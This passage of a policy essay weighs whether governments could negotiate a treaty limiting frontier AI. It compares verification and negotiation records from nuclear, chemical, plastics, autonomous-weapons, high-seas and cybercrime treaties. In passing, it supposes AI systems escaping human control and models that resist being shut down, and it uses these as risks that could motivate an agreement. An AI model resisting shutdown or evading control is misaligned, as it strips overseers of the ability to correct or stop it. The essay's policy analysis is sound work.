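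Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage of measuring physical things, such as the amount of enriched uranium in a container, and experts from different countries can agree on the result. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour before it happens. Inspectors could count chips, which are also physical, but they could not tell from the count whether a particular model was safe.

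Even physical inspections have missed serious violations. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret programme to enrich uranium while nuclear inspectors concentrated on the material it had declared. Governments responded by agreeing on a protocol that gave inspectors wider access. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union built a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Hidden chips would present much the same problem as Iraq's undeclared uranium.

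Chemical weapons may be the closest comparison in one respect, because many ordinary factories handle chemicals that could go into weapons. About 100 international inspectors check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, at commercial plants as well as military sites. But many governments had already concluded that chemical weapons were not very useful in war when they agreed to give them up, and no leading AI power thinks that about frontier AI.

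Large nuclear arsenals also made cheating less rewarding. When each side had thousands of warheads, hiding another 20 would not have changed the outcome of a war. A small violation of an AI treaty would matter much more if it let one country build a far more capable system first.

### Whether shared fear would be enough

Some supporters of a treaty hope that governments will accept limits on AI because they fear the technology itself. A state that expects to lose control of a very powerful AI has a reason not to build it, even if no one checks whether it complies.

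Suppose a country would gain 100 points by building such a system safely, but lose 1,000 if the system escaped control. If the chance of losing control is *f*, the expected result is 100(1 − *f*) − 1,000*f*. The country would expect to lose by building the system if *f* is above about 9%. A government that put the risk at 1% would still expect to gain 89 points.

Fear can help deter a secret project even when it is not strong enough to stop the project alone. At a 5% risk, the project's expected gain falls from 100 to 45. If inspectors could stop the project in time, the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from 71% to 53%.

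An AI catastrophe would spread beyond the country that caused it. A government that expects its rival to build a dangerous system therefore cannot escape the danger by holding back, and may prefer to build the system first because it trusts its own engineers more. Fear of a catastrophe gives both governments a reason to want an agreement, but each still needs to verify that the other has stopped.

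Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Fear of war probably helped. But the treaty still allowed underground tests, and both countries continued to develop new weapons.

The leading AI powers do not yet seem to share this kind of fear. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but they speak for a company, not a government. Kratsios dismisses "speculative risks", and Bessent sees America's lead as protection against dangerous Chinese models. An official who thinks this way could treat more alarming evidence about AI as a reason to go faster.

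The kind of risk the evidence shows may therefore matter as much as how alarming it is. If American testers found that a Chinese model could help design a biological weapon, the US government might conclude that it needed to stay ahead of China. If testers in both countries found that their own models resisted attempts to shut them down, each government would have a reason to slow its own companies. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could help both sides recognise such a result, if they were willing to share it.

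## Talks that failed, and how long success took

People study the cybercrime and high seas treaties as models for AI because governments adopted them. Choosing cases this way can make a method look effective only because nobody has counted the times it failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments hold 20 negotiations and use a package deal in ten of them. Two of those ten succeed, and so do two of the other ten. Someone who looked only at the two successful package deals would credit the method, although it made no difference.

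New global treaties have also become rare. In *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, Kravik (2021) counts fewer than two a year deposited with the UN Secretary-General since 2000, well below the rate of the previous five decades. Governments have kept trying. For example, they have been working on a general convention against terrorism since 2000, and they spent most of the 2010s failing to agree on new rules about detention in civil wars.

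Negotiations on plastic pollution and on autonomous weapons also failed, in the same years as the cybercrime and high seas talks and among the same hostile powers.

### The plastics treaty

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, where governments set the UN's environmental policy, ordered talks on a binding treaty to end plastic pollution. The talks were meant to take two years, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Delegates missed that deadline in South Korea in December 2024 and again failed to agree on a treaty in Geneva in August 2025.

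The main dispute is over how much plastic companies may make. The Assembly's resolution covers the "full life cycle" of plastic, and about 100 countries want the treaty to deal with the growth in production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production, as KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports. Governments also disagree about money, and some developing countries fear they will have to pay into the treaty's fund just because they have plastics factories.

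The plastics treaty negotiators never settled whether they could vote. Their draft rules of procedure left the rule on voting in brackets, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025). Every country therefore had a veto, and those that wanted to keep it had no reason to finish the rules. The cybercrime negotiators, by contrast, had a two-thirds voting rule before they discussed the text. After the Geneva session, many governments proposed switching to majority voting, according to Nation Thailand's *Global plastics pact stalls, petroleum producers reject plastic reduction* (2025), but India and Viet Nam had just insisted on consensus.

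A vote might not have produced a limit on production. Even if all 100 supporters had voted for one, they would have had a two-thirds majority only if no more than 50 countries voted against it. Since 183 countries attended in Geneva, at least 33 of the other 83 would have had to abstain or miss the vote.

The chair's methods did not help. With two days left, he closed the working groups and issued his own text, which replaced a draft on finance that delegates had welcomed as a starting point. Many delegates lost trust in the process. About 15 countries then worked in private on a package covering production, finance, plastic products and decision-making. Japan complained that the chair's last text, issued shortly before 1 a.m., did not adequately reflect the group's work. The high seas negotiators had also relied on a package, closed meetings and a sleepless final session, so those methods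 alone cannot explain their success.

Talks on the plastics treaty resume in Nairobi in March 2027 under a new chair, Julio Cordano, who thinks a deal is possible. His guide for negotiators offers wording that would exclude plastic production from the treaty. If governments choose that wording, they may well get a treaty, and any list of adopted texts will count it as a success, even though it omits what some 100 countries wanted most. Governments could likewise get an AI treaty by leaving out any limit on training.

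### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the framework treaty that Villalobos and Maas cite as a Cold War precedent. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus.

At the parties' review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most of those present wanted to begin negotiating a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they were 77% of its members.

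Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the week. He favours binding rules and is scathing about the outcome, but his account shows in detail how a minority can wear down a text:

| When | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain |
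| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The majority kept making concessions to win both countries over, but the two had little reason to offer anything in return, because a failed conference would also have left them free of new rules.

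A group of experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the international Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that governments had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

### Rule, opposition or subject

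The table sets the two failures beside the two successes:

| Talks | If consensus failed | Main opponents | What strict rules would restrict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High seas | Two-thirds vote | Russia, at the end | Mostly future activities in distant waters | Adopted in 2023 |
| Cybercrime | Two-thirds vote | Western states at first, then Iran and Russia on particular clauses | Criminals, and police powers | Adopted in 2024 |
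| Plastics | No agreed rule | United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers | The output of a large industry | No text after more than four years |
| Autonomous weapons | No vote | Russia and the United States | Weapons that armed forces are adopting | Two more years of drafting |

The consensus rule prevented negotiations on autonomous weapons in November, when supporters probably had enough votes to open them. But a vote would not have made Russia or the United States accept the result. In 2006 the same convention failed to agree on talks about cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller ones. A group of governments then worked outside the convention and adopted a ban in 2008. Kravik notes that most of the major producers and users, with about 90% of the world's stockpile, stayed away.

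The plastics talks probably failed more because of their subject than because of their decision rule. A production limit would reduce sales for an industry that matters a great deal to several governments, and those governments would have opposed it under any procedure. Because there was no vote, their opposition was enough to stop everyone else.

Governments could vote if they failed to reach consensus in both of the successful negotiations, but in neither of the failed ones. Four cases are too few to show that the option to vote led to success, especially since the failed talks also threatened an established industry or a military advantage. Governments have also adopted treaties by consensus, including the Paris Agreement and a 2009 treaty that helps ports turn away illegal fishing boats.

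A strict limit on frontier AI would threaten a very valuable industry and a possible military advantage, so an AI treaty adopted by vote could have the same problem as the cluster munitions ban.

### Why the law of the sea kept producing treaties

In the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, Kravik asks why governments kept making treaties about the sea while treaty-making stagnated in other fields. He mainly blames the great powers' inability to negotiate new binding rules, and gives three reasons why the sea was different.

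Governments broadly accept the basic rules in the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. Even when they quarrel over an island, they usually argue about what the convention entitles them to.

Power at sea is also spread unusually widely, since even small island states with little other influence have rights over large areas of ocean. A treaty on the sea can therefore be useful even if some large countries stay out, and large countries know this. The United States, Russia and Japan tried to keep the high seas agreement non-binding as late as 2015 but gave way to a determined majority.

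The last reason is that governments often negotiated about the sea in forums that did not require consensus. The UN's space committee does require it, and has not produced a treaty since 1979.

Kravik directs the Norwegian foreign ministry's section on treaty law and the law of the sea, so he may be biased in favor of his own field. He concedes that some of its recent treaties were technical and so easier to negotiate. His predictions are a partial test of his judgment. He correctly expected governments to finish the high seas treaty, but he thought the cybercrime talks were highly unlikely to attract many countries beyond those that had voted to start them. Germany and Australia voted against starting the talks but have since signed the resulting treaty, along with many others. It has only three ratifications, however, so he could still prove partly right about which countries it binds.

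AI falls well short of two of Kravik's three conditions. Governments have no accepted body of basic law on AI development on which to base their arguments, and the United States rejects the idea of global governance altogether. Power is also concentrated in two countries rather than spread among many. Kravik warns that where power is this unequal, strong states can let weaker ones negotiate whatever they like, because the result will hardly affect the strong states. The third condition, about procedure, is the only one governments could meet simply by deciding to.

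One agreement in his survey is more encouraging. In 2018 the United States, Russia, China and seven other parties signed a temporary ban on unregulated commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. The five coastal states began talks in 2010 and later invited the others. The parties acted before melting ice had let fishing fleets in, so no company lost income. A ban on superintelligence would also come before the technology existed, but AI companies are already spending heavily to build more capable systems, and their investors expect a return.

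### Whether adopted treaties achieve their aims

Adoption is a low standard of success. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues examined whether treaties change anything. They looked for every quantitative study of the effects of a treaty among more than two countries, found 224, and pooled the results of the 82 better-quality studies. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with one of the researchers.

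Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but the researchers found no measurable effect overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Studies even linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards because they face few consequences for breaking them.

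Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Treaties negotiated in larger forums also seemed to have smaller effects, as supporters of a great-power agreement would expect, but Poirier and Hoffman call this evidence only suggestive.

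*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the study plan published in advance, already included comparisons by field, enforcement and number of parties. This makes it less likely that the researchers went looking for striking patterns after seeing the data.

Their conclusion is open to several objections. To combine very different studies, they converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). Suppose one study finds that a treaty reduced pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 1%. Its Z-statistic is 2. A study with four times as much data might find the same 2% reduction with a standard error of 0.5%, for a Z-statistic of 4. The treaty had the same effect in both cases, so a high Z-statistic partly reflects how much data the researchers had, and there is plenty of data on trade.

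The finding on enforcement may also confuse cause and effect. The work of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom implies that governments accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply. A treaty with penalties might then succeed because its members were willing, and adding the same penalties to a treaty among reluctant states might only drive them away. A finding of "no measurable effect" can also reflect poor measurement, since it is hard to count the wars or accidents that a security treaty prevented. Poirier and Hoffman ask for better and broader evidence.

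Even with these doubts, the synthesis is a reason not to treat the two UN treaties as proven models. Neither treaty provides for fining or expelling a party that breaks its rules. The high seas treaty's compliance committee is meant to help parties comply, not to punish them. An AI treaty that only required developers to publish test results would rely on transparency, which did not improve outcomes in the studies that Hoffman and colleagues pooled. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes penalties, such as denying access to chips, but governments have shown no sign of accepting it.

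### How long the two treaties took

The time a treaty takes depends a great deal on where the count begins:

| Interval | Cybercrime treaty | High seas treaty |
|---|---|---|
| From the early proposal to adoption | 7 years 2 months, from Russia's draft of October 2017 | 18 years 7 months, from the creation of a UN working group in November 2004 |
| From mandate to adoption | 5 years | 5 years 6 months |
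| From adoption to entry into force | Not in force after nearly 2 years | 2 years 7 months |
| From the early proposal to entry into force | Not in force after more than 9 years | 21 years 2 months |

If the General Assembly ordered talks on an AI treaty in December 2027 and governments moved at the pace of the high seas treaty, they would adopt a text in June 2033, and it would take effect in January 2036. This assumes they could skip the 13 years of preliminary discussion that came before the high seas mandate.

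Nobody knows whether a treaty that took effect in 2036 would be too late. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues in late 2023, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance that they would by 2047. The survey is now old, and its midpoint was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. A 2036 treaty would take effect before the 2047 midpoint but after the 2027 date. An AI system could also help someone make a biological weapon long before it could outperform humans at every task.

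Even if the danger came late, a fixed limit on training compute would be useless by 2036. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing operations needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of more than 6,000 in eight years.

### Treaties that governments made quickly

Governments can agree on a treaty much faster than this. The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. In July, experts met in Vienna to draft a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Governments adopted it on 26 September, and it took effect on 27 October, six months after the explosion.

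The shock was essential, but the experts could also build on voluntary guidelines for reporting radioactive releases, which the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued in 1985 and governments had not been willing to make binding. The convention also required little. A country must tell its neighbours and the agency when an accident may send significant radiation across a border, and give details such as the time and place. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect, compared with 60 for the high seas treaty.

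Within months of Chernobyl, governments accepted a duty to share news of nuclear accidents, but they took eight years to adopt a treaty on running nuclear plants safely. That treaty, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, is fairly weak because it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than on penalties.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty restricted the great powers themselves, which makes it a more relevant precedent for limits on AI. American, British and Soviet negotiators began their final talks in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled the text ten days later. The treaty took effect on 10 October. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given both sides a reason to want an agreement.

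Those ten days came after nearly five years of formal talks, which began in Geneva in October 1958. By 1963 each government knew what the other would accept. They had failed to agree on a complete ban because some underground tests were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. In August 1962 Britain and the United States had proposed a treaty that would still allow underground tests. The negotiators in Moscow accepted that proposal's approach and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory.

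The treaty was quick partly because only three governments negotiated it. France and China refused to join and continued testing in the atmosphere for years. Countries have also made treaties quickly by negotiating without the states that had the most to lose. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took less than four months from the first negotiating session to adoption in 2017, and no nuclear-armed state participated.

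In both the 1963 and 1986 treaties, a shock persuaded governments to act, and they drew on earlier work to write the text. A rule that AI developers must report serious incidents could be negotiated in the same way as the 1986 convention. Governments would need to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident and whom to tell, and the alert channel that the United States and China promised in September would give them some practice. A limit on AI training is more like the 1963 test ban, because it depends on years of technical work on what each side can detect. If that work isn't done before a shock comes, governments may settle for a notification rule because it is the only text they have ready.

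Waiting for a shock is also more dangerous with AI. A few months after Chernobyl, governments could still meet in Vienna and write rules for the next accident. They might not get that chance after an engineered pandemic or a lasting loss of control over AI.

### Applying a treaty before it takes effect

Governments can shorten the wait after adoption through **provisional application**, in which a state agrees to follow a treaty, or part of it, before the treaty is in force for that state. The 1986 notification convention and the high seas treaty both allow this. Under the general law of treaties, a state can normally end provisional application by telling the other states that it no longer intends to join.

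Provisional application of a treaty can last for decades. A group of countries began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally in January 1948, and it governed much of world trade on that basis until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

Provisional application can also be very fast when the institutions already exist. After a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened to bomb Syria. On 14 September Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and said it would apply it provisionally during the 30-day wait before it became binding. Inspectors arrived on 1 October. They could start that quickly because the convention, in force since 1997, already had trained staff, agreed methods and a list of banned chemicals. Syria later proved to have hidden part of its programme.

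The United States and China could agree to apply the reporting and inspection parts of an AI treaty from the day they signed it, while their legislatures considered the rest. That might save two or three years, but it would not shorten the talks before signature, which took most of the time in both UN treaties. Either government could also withdraw from the arrangement at short notice.
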